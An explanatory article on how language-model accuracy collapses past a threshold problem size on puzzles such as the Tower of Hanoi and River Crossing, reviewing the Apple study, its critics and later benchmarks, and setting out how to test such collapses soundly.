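# Sudden collapse of AI model accuracy beyond a threshold problem size: how to test it and what it says about future models

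## What it means for accuracy to collapse with problem size

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually do worse on a problem as it gets bigger. On some families of problems the drop is abrupt, and a model that answers almost everything correctly up to a certain size gets almost nothing right a little beyond it. Researchers call this an accuracy collapse. They disagree about what causes it and whether it can be used to predict anything about future models. Much of the argument has been about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

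### One puzzle at many sizes

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas introduced the Tower of Hanoi in 1883. The puzzle has three pegs and a number of disks, all of different sizes. The disks all start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a stack and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

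Three disks take seven moves. The small disk goes to the third peg, the middle disk to the second, and the small disk on top of the middle one. That frees the large disk, which goes to the third peg. The small disk then goes to the first peg, the middle disk onto the large one, and the small disk on top of the middle one.

Larger towers work the same way. Before the largest of N disks can move, the other N - 1 must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again onto the largest disk. Each added disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2^N - 1 moves. That is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

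*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested several models on this puzzle. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved the five-disk tower nearly every time but almost never solved towers of eight or more disks. This is odd because the same method works at any size and gets no harder to follow. Every second move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place.

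The number of disks is the *problem size*, which a tester increases to make a problem harder without changing its rules. The number of moves is the *solution length*, meaning how many steps a correct solution takes. Here the solution length grows far faster than the problem size, which matters for almost everything that follows.

A model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The Apple test asked for each move as three numbers in brackets, giving the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply to the Apple study, counts about 10 tokens per move, and *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) counts about 12. The full list of moves for eight disks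 therefore takes between 2,500 and 3,100 tokens.

The *output budget* is the largest number of tokens a model may write in one response. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 128,000 for the company's current models. Because each extra disk doubles the list of moves, doubling the budget makes room for only one more disk. At 10 tokens per move, the limit rises from 12 disks to 13.

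Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run as a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. The pieces of text in that reasoning, called *thinking tokens*, use up the output budget along with the list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues ran the model with and without this reasoning and found that the reasoning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

In the Apple study, a program checked each answer by replaying its moves one by one. It accepted any legal list of moves that ended with the tower on the third peg, even one longer than the minimum, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Under this *all-or-nothing scoring*, an answer with 254 legal moves and one illegal move gets the same zero as an answer whose first move is illegal.

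### A smooth decline and a collapse

An *accuracy curve* shows the share of problems a model solves at each problem size. The two curves below are invented. In each, the model gets 25 attempts at every size, the same number Shojaee and colleagues used.

| Disks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 88% | 80% | 72% | 60% | 48% | 40% | 28% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

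Model A's accuracy declines smoothly, by 8 or 12 points with each added disk. Model B's accuracy *collapses*, meaning that it falls from high to near zero over a narrow range of sizes. Both models average 64% over all eight sizes, so they would look equal on a benchmark that published only the average. A tester who stopped at seven disks would think B was much better and have no reason to expect a sharp drop at eight.

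The *threshold size* is the size at which a given model's accuracy falls below a stated level, here 50% unless another level is given. It is eight disks for both models, so the threshold alone does not reveal a collapse either. In a collapse, the threshold changes little when a different level is chosen. At a 90% level, A's threshold drops to four disks while B's stays at eight. At a 10% level, B's threshold is nine disks, and A has not reached its threshold even at ten.

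Twenty-five attempts are enough to establish a fall like B's. Four successes in 25 are consistent with a true success rate of about 6% to 35%, and 24 in 25 with a rate of 80% or more, so the two ranges are far apart. The same number of attempts gives much less information about A. Its 60% at seven disks and 48% at eight could easily come from the same underlying rate, and its real threshold could well be a disk lower or higher than it appears in the table.

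*PRIME* (2026) reports that accuracy on a puzzle declined smoothly as the board got larger, by about 2.7% per unit of board size across the models tested. But the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rose and fell along the way, with local peaks of 97% at size 8 and 93% at size 10. A low score at one size is therefore weak evidence of a collapse unless scores at the next few sizes are also low.

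Whether a fall in accuracy looks sudden also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Model B drops from 96% to 16% between seven disks and eight, which looks sheer when plotted against the number of disks. But the added disk lengthens the solution from 127 moves to 255. Plotted against solution length, the drop looks like a slope, because it spans 128 moves, while all the successes before it, from three disks to seven, span only 120. The axis is therefore worth checking before looking for an explanation of a collapse.

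### Growing problems and improving models

An accuracy curve shows how one model's accuracy changes as the problem grows. A different graph shows how accuracy on a fixed problem, such as the eight-disk tower, changes as newer, better models come out. People easily confuse the two because both have accuracy on the vertical axis and can show a sudden change.

Suppose that three successive models collapse at seven, nine and eleven disks, so the threshold rises by two disks each time. On the eight-disk tower, accuracy jumps from close to zero for the first model to close to 100% for the second. The six-disk and twelve-disk towers show no such progress, because all three models do well on the former and fail on the latter. A sharp collapse in each model's accuracy is enough to turn steady progress into a sudden gain on a fixed problem, so a graph of one model's accuracy across problem sizes cannot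 replace a graph of successive models' accuracy on one problem, or the reverse.

In its measurements of software tasks, the evaluation organisation METR separates how one model's success rate changes with task length from how performance changes between models. For each model in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against the time a human expert needs for the task, and uses it to find the duration at which the chance is 50%. METR then compares this duration across models and finds that it has grown exponentially since 2019, a trend that no single model's curve could show, however steep.

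METR's 50% success rate also means something different from 50% on a puzzle test. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its middling score came from averaging tasks it could do with tasks it could not. The eight-disk tower in the Apple study is a single puzzle, set up the same way each time, so 50% there would mean the model solves it on half of its attempts.

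*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure similar to threshold size called horizon length, which is the number of steps at which a model's accuracy on the whole task first drops below 50%. Progress on the Tower of Hanoi looks much smaller when measured in disks than in steps. A model that can carry out twice as many steps as its predecessor can handle only one more disk, and a model that can carry out ten times as many can handle about three more.

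The threshold also varies between models on the same puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on the Tower of Hanoi at rising levels of difficulty. All of them solved the first two levels reliably, but at the fourth, accuracy collapsed for every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

Even for one model, the threshold depends on how the tester puts the question, so a reported threshold is incomplete without a description of the procedure. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places. When they asked for one move at a time and showed the model only the current position, it failed beyond 11 pieces a side. When they also had it write out several moves ahead at the difficult points, and compared the versions, it reached 13.

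### What a collapse could mean for a forecast

Forecasters care about collapses because the same curve supports very different predictions. If it reflects a lasting limit in how language models work, later models will fail at about the same problem size or improve very little. If it reflects a limit of only this year's models, the threshold will rise as models improve. If the test is flawed, the curve is not good evidence about what current or future models can do.

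The Apple result has been interpreted in all of these ways. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers. Sinha and colleagues attributed the failures to mistakes in carrying out a long series of steps, which larger models are better at doing. Lawsen blamed mainly the design of the experiment. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the models failed the puzzles because they ran out of output tokens, and that the Apple paper owed much of its fame to a title that pleased people who already considered language models overhyped.

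Each of these readings predicts high accuracy on one side of the threshold and failure on the other, so the curve alone is not enough to choose between them. That requires finding the cause of the collapse. There are five main candidates, and more than one may contribute to the same curve. It makes sense to start with the test, because a collapse caused by a bad test doesn't need to be explained by anything about the model.

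1. Some of the test items may be faulty, like the river-crossing puzzles in the first version of the Apple study that, as Lawsen pointed out, nobody could have solved.
2. The model may run out of output budget, or may cut its answer short well before it has to.
3. Small errors may add up over a long solution, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a formula in which such errors alone keep accuracy near 100% on short tasks and bring it down on long ones.
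4. The problem may call for search, so that the model has to follow many possible paths before it can tell which next step is right, and Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, found abrupt drops in accuracy as the amount of search increased.
5. The model may have met only small versions of the problem in training, which is what Shojaee and colleagues suspect in the case of river crossing, where models failed on a solution of just 11 moves.

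## Where collapses have been measured

The Tower of Hanoi is one of four puzzles in the Apple study, which Shojaee and colleagues released in June 2025 and revised for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Other researchers have since looked for collapses in logic problems, Sudoku, arithmetic and other tasks. They found collapses on some tasks and gradual declines in accuracy on others, but several of the reported collapses were measured at too few problem sizes to distinguish them from gradual declines.

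### The four puzzles in the Apple study

Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles because they could not interpret a result from mathematics exams. Reasoning models outscored ordinary ones by more on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one. The newer exam may have required more reasoning, or the older questions may have been in the models' training data, which would have narrowed the gap on the 2024 exam. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024 while the models did worse, which points to the second explanation. Puzzles let a tester avoid published exam questions and increase the problem size one step at a time.

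Besides the Tower of Hanoi, the study used three other puzzles whose solution is also a list of moves. In Checkers Jumping, red pieces stand at the left of a row and blue pieces at the right, with one empty space between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A piece can only move forward, either into the empty space next to it or by jumping over one piece of the other colour.

In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more pairs.

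Blocks World starts with lettered blocks in two stacks. The model has to combine them into one stack that alternates blocks from the two original stacks, moving only the top block of a stack at a time and using a third spot as workspace.

Solution length grows very differently in the four puzzles. The last column gives the size at and above which DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models in the study, solved almost nothing.

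| Puzzle | Problem size N | Length of the shortest solution | DeepSeek-R1 near zero from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N - 1 moves | 9 disks (511 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | pieces on each side | (N + 1)^2 - 1 moves | 4 a side (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor-agent pairs | roughly proportional to N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks |

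Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared two pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base. They also measured the accuracy of a smaller version of R1 and of OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings of reasoning effort. The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the thresholds in the study describe the systems of early 2025.

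Each prompt gave the rules, a small worked example and the answer format. It also included an instruction to list every move, both in the final answer and for each solution the model considered while reasoning. The authors discarded answers in the wrong format and analysed 25 correctly formatted attempts at each size. The program that replayed the moves also recorded the position of the first illegal move, which gives more information about a failure than the all-or-nothing score.

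### How accuracy fell in each puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi results fit the definition of a collapse best. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine, a slightly higher threshold than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The study includes results for neighbouring sizes around both thresholds, so wide gaps between data points do not explain the drop.

River Crossing is weaker evidence of a sudden collapse. Accuracy was already near zero for most models at three pairs, and two pairs is about the smallest puzzle worth setting. The revised study no longer includes puzzles with more than five pairs, some of which had no solution. A model that succeeds at two pairs and fails at three, four and five has failed early, but there are hardly any smaller sizes that could show steady success before the drop.

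In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy declined gradually. It solved 44.1% of its attempts with four blocks, and its accuracy fell to near zero only at 30. Its threshold size is therefore four blocks or fewer if the threshold is set at 50% accuracy, but far higher if it is set close to zero.

The two exact percentages for R1 come from a side experiment on how the model selects words. They cannot be based on 25 attempts, which can only give multiples of 4%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall pattern, but it is a reason not to give the decimals much weight.

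Shojaee and colleagues describe the same overall pattern for all the reasoning models they tested. Accuracy declines gradually as the puzzle grows, then drops to near zero beyond a size that differs from model to model. This description is closer to the data than the popular version of the result, in which accuracy stays perfect until it collapses.

### When reasoning helped

Reasoning models write far more tokens per answer than ordinary ones, so comparing single answers favours them. To correct for this, Shojaee and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens, which let the ordinary models make more attempts. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The results, averaged over the four puzzles, fell into what they call three regimes.

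On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, and extra attempts did not help.

The researchers also extracted every complete solution that Claude wrote down in its reasoning and checked each one with the same program that checked the final answers. On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, a habit known as overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, the wrong solutions tended to come first and the correct one late. Beyond the threshold size, the reasoning contained no correct solutions.

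In the Tower of Hanoi, these three patterns appeared at one to four disks, five to seven, and eight or more. The third pattern rules out one simple explanation for the failures, that the model worked out the right list of moves but made mistakes copying it into the final answer.

### The fall in thinking tokens

As the puzzles grew, the models at first used more thinking tokens. Near the threshold size, the number stopped rising and then fell, even though the puzzles were still getting harder. This result surprised the authors most. The fall was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in most cases it began when the models were well below their output limit.

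People had hoped that reasoning models would handle harder problems by thinking for longer. If a model has tokens left and stops using them just when it starts to fail, a larger token budget will not help by itself. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a built-in limit on how far their reasoning can grow with the problem's difficulty.

The fall in response length can have several causes, however. A model may lose track of the puzzle, or it may abandon a list of a thousand moves as too long to write. Either would lower the token count, so the count alone cannot show which occurred.

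### What the Apple authors concluded

Shojaee and colleagues concluded from these results that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", meaning reasoning that carries over from the problems a model can already do to larger problems with the same rules. They cited the near-zero accuracy that every model they tested reached on every puzzle, with or without reasoning. They also cited the fall in thinking tokens, which they interpreted as a limit that more computing at the time of answering would not remove.

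They also report that giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle did not raise their accuracy, and that the first wrong move sometimes came earlier in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one. They thought both results suggested that the models were not consistently applying a method, because someone who can apply a method should be able to follow one they are given, and should get about as far in a large puzzle as in a small one.

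The paper limits its claim, noting that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning and may not represent problems that need knowledge of the world. Its evidence consists of what the models wrote, because the inner workings of most of them were not accessible.

### Logic problems with several falls

A collapse on four move-by-move puzzles could be peculiar to such puzzles. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar collapse in logic problems. Each problem gives a set of statements in English, such as "all playful cats are fluffy", and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The answer is one word, so the model doesn't have to write out a long list of moves. Random guessing is right a third of the time, so the lowest point of the accuracy curve is about 33% instead of zero.

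Logic problems have no natural measure of size like the number of disks, so the paper defines a score. A problem gets 1 point for each "and" or "or", 2 for each "not", "all" or "some", 3 for each "if", and 3.5 for each "either, but not both". Each reasoning step the answer takes adds 2 more. The score is the square root of the total. A problem with five ifs, five alls, two nots, one "and" and three steps has 15 + 10 + 4 + 1 + 6 = 36 points, so its score is 6.

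The authors tested 16 models, mostly small open ones, and sorted the problems by score into nine groups. These are the results for five of the models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 95 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 70 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 92 | 90 | 84 | 70 | 50 | 51 | 42 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95 | 91 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 54 | 44 |
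| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81 | 68 | 46 | 35 | 41 | 53 | 38 | 23 | 36 |

Zhang and colleagues say that accuracy holds steady over some ranges of difficulty and drops abruptly in others. They call the drops logical phase transitions, comparing them to ice melting and water boiling. Most models have one or two. Among the four Gemma models, those with 4 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) have two, while the smallest and the largest have one. If this is right, a single threshold size doesn't fully describe the collapse, because a model can lose part of its accuracy at one level of difficulty and most of the rest at another.

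The table supports a milder version of the claim. Qwen3-14B comes closest to a collapse, falling from 79% to 32% between the fifth group and the eighth. Its drop from 70.1% to 45.5% between the sixth and seventh groups is the largest between neighbouring groups for any of the 16 models. GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1 decline gradually, never losing more than 13 points from one group to the next, and both are still well above guessing at the end.

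Nine data points are also too few to establish two separate falls in one curve. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rises from 35% to 53% between the fourth and sixth groups, then falls to 23%, which is worse than guessing. If accuracy can rise by 18 percentage points while the problems are supposedly getting harder, a drop of similar size may not mark a real boundary either.

The score affects how steep the curves look because it is a square root, so each step along the axis adds more difficulty than the last. Going from 3 to 4 adds 7 points, and going from 8 to 9 adds 17, so a steady decline would look steeper towards the right. The researchers also chose the points for each kind of word by trying different values and keeping those that best tracked the models' accuracy. That makes a decline along the axis very likely, though not a sudden one.

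In one of their own checks, accuracy fell more gradually. Harder problems tend to have more statements, so they compared problems with similar numbers of statements. As the score rose, accuracy fell from 78% to 67%, 62% and then 50% on problems with roughly 14 to 17 statements, and from 97% to 95%, 93% and then 85% on problems with five or fewer. The score therefore measures something besides length.

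Zhang and colleagues also tried to shift the points where accuracy falls. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 75.5% on the easiest third or so of the range, but only from 38.6% to 39.4% on the hardest part. Extra training on logic problems, arranged from easy to hard, then raised accuracy on the hardest part to 46.8%. They conclude that prompting and training raise accuracy without shifting the point where it starts to drop. But on a sloping curve, raising accuracy at every level also moves the point where it crosses 50%, so a forecaster who uses threshold size would record some progress.

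### Nine puzzles at a few levels of difficulty

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) covers more kinds of puzzle and includes stronger models than the Apple study. Its nine tasks include the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The six models range from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. As in the Apple study, a program checks every answer and accepts only complete, valid solutions.

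The share of puzzles solved, averaged over all tasks and models, was high at the first difficulty level and fell most steeply between the third and the fourth. The drop was clearest in the water-jug puzzle, in which the solver has to measure out an exact amount using two jugs. All six models solved it at the first three levels, only Gemini 3 Pro solved it at the fourth, and none did at the fifth.

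Results differed on other tasks. Boolean satisfiability requires choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a formula holds. Most models failed it from the third level on, but GPT-5 Pro succeeded at all six levels. On Rubik's Cube, every model succeeded at the first three levels, but only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth. Sudoku showed no collapse because accuracy was very low from the start. Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro had any success, and only at the first level.

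The paper describes these results as abrupt, but its design cannot show how abrupt they are. Each task has only five or six levels, and there may be many intermediate sizes between one level and the next. The paper acknowledges that finer steps might reveal a gradual decline. It also does not state how many puzzles each model received at each level. If it was only one or two, a single mistake could change the result at that level from success to failure.

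The paper also defines its levels partly by the expected outcome. The third is where "systematic errors begin to appear", and the fifth is "beyond typical LRM [large reasoning model] capacity". It is therefore less of a discovery than it seems that models start to make errors at the third level and mostly fail at the fifth. The paper places the collapse threshold wherever accuracy falls fastest, but every declining curve has a steepest part, even a smooth one, so locating it does not establish a collapse.

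The study also uses "collapse" differently, to mean an answer that was incomplete or unreadable, as opposed to a complete answer that broke a rule. Nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's results were collapses in this sense, while GPT-5 Pro had almost none and solved about 80% of its puzzles. A model that scores zero at some level may therefore have given many incomplete or unreadable answers and few complete but wrong ones.

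The study adds evidence that the Apple result extends beyond the four puzzles and the models of early 2025. Later and stronger models also went from reliable success to failure on several tasks. The study does not show whether this happened over one added step of difficulty or many.

### Tasks where accuracy declined gradually or even rose

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models on BeyondBench, a benchmark that generates new problems for 44 tasks. The results include both sudden and gradual declines, so the two can be compared. Each open model got 1,000 problems per variation of a task and each commercial model got 100, far more than in the Apple study. The researchers left out sizes at which a correct answer would not fit in the model's output budget.

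Accuracy collapsed on some tasks. Most of the open models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. In matrix chain multiplication, the task is to find the order of multiplying a series of matrices that takes the fewest calculations. Models did well up to a limit of between seven and ten matrices, beyond which their accuracy dropped to near zero. The matrix task is a helpful addition because the problem grows by one matrix at a time and the answer stays short.

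The Sudoku result is harder to interpret. Models solved 80% to 90% of four-by-four puzzles, which have 16 cells, and fewer than 10% of standard nine-by-nine puzzles, which have 81. Because the two sizes are so far apart, the scores don't show whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually between them. The results are consistent with the April 2026 study, which used nine-by-nine grids and found failure almost from the start.

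Accuracy on arithmetic and sorting declined in a roughly straight line as the problems grew. The arithmetic tasks used lists of 8 to 64 numbers, and accuracy did not suddenly collapse at any size. Accuracy was steadier still on graph colouring, in which the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored 100% on networks with 12 points and 77% on networks with 40.

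Larger problems are not always harder, even when they take more work. In one task, cryptarithmetic, accuracy rose with problem size. These puzzles replace the digits in a sum with letters, as in SEND + MORE = MONEY, and the solver has to work out which digit each letter stands for. GPT-OSS solved 78.0% of the puzzles with short words and 90.4% of those with longer ones. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger puzzles have more structure for a model to use. Each extra column of the sum adds a condition that the digits must meet, which gives the solver another clue.

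The reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 scored higher overall than the weaker models but showed the same division between tasks, with accuracy falling suddenly on some and holding up on others.

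## Checking that the problems are solvable and the scoring is sound

A collapse needs explaining only if the problems beyond the threshold size can be solved and the tester would have accepted a correct answer. The first version of the Apple study did not meet this condition in River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents share a small boat.

### When River Crossing can be solved

River Crossing is an old puzzle with new characters. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) traces it to a collection by the medieval scholar Alcuin, in which three jealous husbands and their wives cross a river in a boat that holds two. Later variants have four or five couples and a boat that holds three.

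Whether everyone can get across depends on the number of pairs and on k, the number of people the boat holds. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule. Any number of pairs can cross if k is 4 or more, but at most three pairs can cross if k is 2, and at most five if k is 3.

The limit of five pairs comes from the rule that no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. A boat for three can carry only one complete pair, and a pair has to bring it back, so ferrying pairs makes no progress. Instead, some actors cross first and up to three agents then join them, which puts at most three pairs on the far bank. One pair rows back, leaving two. The agents still on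 the near bank must then all cross in one boatload, so there can be at most three of them. Adding the two pairs on the far bank gives five.

A boat that holds four removes the limit. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and each round trip leaves one more pair on the far bank. With 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but the solver only has to repeat the same two moves.

### The impossible puzzles in the Apple study

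The first version of the Apple study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen pointed out in June 2025 that these have no solution. The checking program accepted only a valid list of moves, so a model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero. Lawsen wrote that models were being marked down for recognising unsolvable problems, but quoted no answer in which a model had recognised one.

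A short program would have caught the mistake. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, which gives 8,192 possible arrangements. A computer can search them all almost instantly. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022) note in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* that a standard path-finding method quickly finds one solution to such a puzzle, and that only listing every solution takes a long time.

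Shojaee and colleagues replied in an appendix to the revised paper. They dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, without saying that these were impossible, and pointed out that the models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is a fair answer to Lawsen's objection, because three pairs can cross in a boat for two, so the near-zero scores at that size are real failures.

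However, success at two pairs, the only smaller size, would be weak evidence of ability, because the prompt's worked example is a complete solution for two actors and two agents, which a model could copy. This weakens the already thin evidence for a sudden collapse in River Crossing. The boat is also larger from four pairs on, so the four-pair puzzle is not simply the next size up.

The wording of the prompt may have caused some failures too. The revised paper quotes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on the two-pair puzzle, which includes a statement that the constraint is unclear. Shojaee and colleagues present this as a failure of comprehension, but the prompt does not state whether people in a boat that has just landed count as being on the bank. The checking program tests both banks after every crossing, so a solution based on a different reading of the rule could be marked as a failure.

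### When a larger puzzle is easier

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test using only puzzles that have solutions. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly the same prompts, with 2 to 100 pairs and a boat that held two, three or four, and ran each combination ten times.

The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, even though most of the models in the Apple study had failed with three pairs in such a boat. It succeeded least often and used the most tokens with four and five pairs in a boat for three.

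So the number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty when the boat's size also changes. A hundred pairs can cross in a boat for four using one simple idea, though it takes many moves. Five pairs in a boat for three need far fewer moves, but there is very little room for error because a sixth pair would make the puzzle impossible.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the difficulty at five pairs partly by saying that puzzles with more pairs and the same boat have a broader range of solutions. By the rule in their own paper, those puzzles have no solution. This does not affect their measurements, because they tested only solvable combinations, but their results do not show that adding pairs makes a puzzle easier when the boat stays the same.

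A plot of these results against the number of pairs alone would show accuracy dropping at four and five pairs and then recovering. A tester who stopped at five pairs would have reported a collapse. On any puzzle with a second setting, larger versions can be easier than smaller ones, so a tester should hold the other settings fixed and check whether accuracy recovers at larger sizes.

### Asking for one thing and checking another

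Lawsen also found a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring in Blocks World, where the model has to rearrange lettered blocks. The prompt, as Lawsen quotes it, required "the minimum sequence of moves", but the checking program accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the instruction would have spent effort looking for a shorter solution than the program required.

The first version of the paper prompted models to solve Checkers Jumping in the minimum number of moves. The revised version prompts them only for "the sequence of moves", although its main text still gives the objective as finding the minimum number. The difference in wording doesn't matter for this puzzle, because every valid solution has the same number of moves. Pieces can only move forward, and every red piece has to pass every blue piece exactly once, by a jump.

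Whether the shortest solution is required could matter more in Blocks World. Lawsen notes that a nearly shortest solution can be found quickly but that finding the very shortest is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. But that result covers arbitrary arrangements of blocks. Shojaee and colleagues used a single regular pattern at each size, whose shortest solution may be easy to find.

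Lawsen did not measure how much the wording affected accuracy. Giving a model the same puzzles with both wordings would show this. If the threshold size is the same, the mismatch did not cause the collapse.

### How little a score of zero proves

Even with sound puzzles, a model that can sometimes succeed may score zero by chance. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a puzzle will fail all 25 attempts in a test like Apple's about 7% of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07).

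Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which the observed run of failures would have a 2.5% chance of happening. For 25 failures, that is the value of p at which (1 - p)^25 = 0.025, or about 14%. The limit drops as the number of attempts rises:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true success rate in the 95% interval |
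|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 25 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

The difference between 0% and 14% matters little for deciding whether accuracy has collapsed, since both are far below 90%, but it matters a good deal for judging what the model can do. Someone with a program that checks solutions could let a model with a 14% success rate try 25 times and would get at least one correct solution about 98% of the time, while extra attempts wouldn't help a model that never succeeds.

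The same caution applies to perfect scores. The best possible result for any combination in the River Crossing replication was ten successes in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%.

### Sizes that are too far apart

Suppose a model solves every puzzle with 5 blocks and loses 5 percentage points of accuracy with each added block, reaching zero at 25. A tester who tries only 5 and 25 blocks will see accuracy fall from 100% to zero in one step, and can't tell from those two results whether the decline was gradual or sudden.

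More attempts at the same two sizes, in this example or in the Sudoku test by Srivastava and colleagues, would make both scores more precise but would not measure accuracy at the sizes in between.

The tester can fix this by testing the size halfway between the two sizes. In the invented example, the model would solve half of the puzzles with 15 blocks, which suggests a gradual decline. If the score were close to 100% or close to zero, the tester could halve the remaining gap and test again. Five rounds are enough to narrow a gap of 20 blocks to one block.

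### Scores that come from guessing

When a question has only a few possible answers, guessing sets a floor on accuracy. The floor is 33% for the logic problems that Zhang and colleagues used and 50% for evenly balanced yes-or-no questions.

Guessing makes a complete failure look like a partial success. If a model solves some of the three-answer problems and guesses evenly on the rest, an accuracy of 50% means that it solved only 25% and guessed correctly on a third of the other 75%. The midpoint between pure guessing and a perfect score is about 67%, which is a more sensible threshold than 50%. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 Mini first falls below 50% in the ninth and hardest group of problems, but it falls below 67% in the seventh.

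This correction assumes that a model that is guessing picks each answer equally often. A model that cannot solve the problems may instead give the same answer every time, such as "uncertain", and its score will then equal the share of problems for which that answer is right. If that share varies with problem size, accuracy will change even though the model's ability has not. A tester can prevent this by making each answer correct equally often at every size.

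### One success or success every time

The same answers can also give very different scores depending on how many attempts must succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

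The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They scored 100% on question families when one success in four attempts was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when every attempt had to succeed. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The best models would seem to have nothing left to learn on these questions if judged only by the lenient score, and would seem unreliable at simple tasks if judged only by the strict one.

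Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each of its four questions, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and passed 92.4% of families. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978^16). Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in the families it failed, about ten of the 136.

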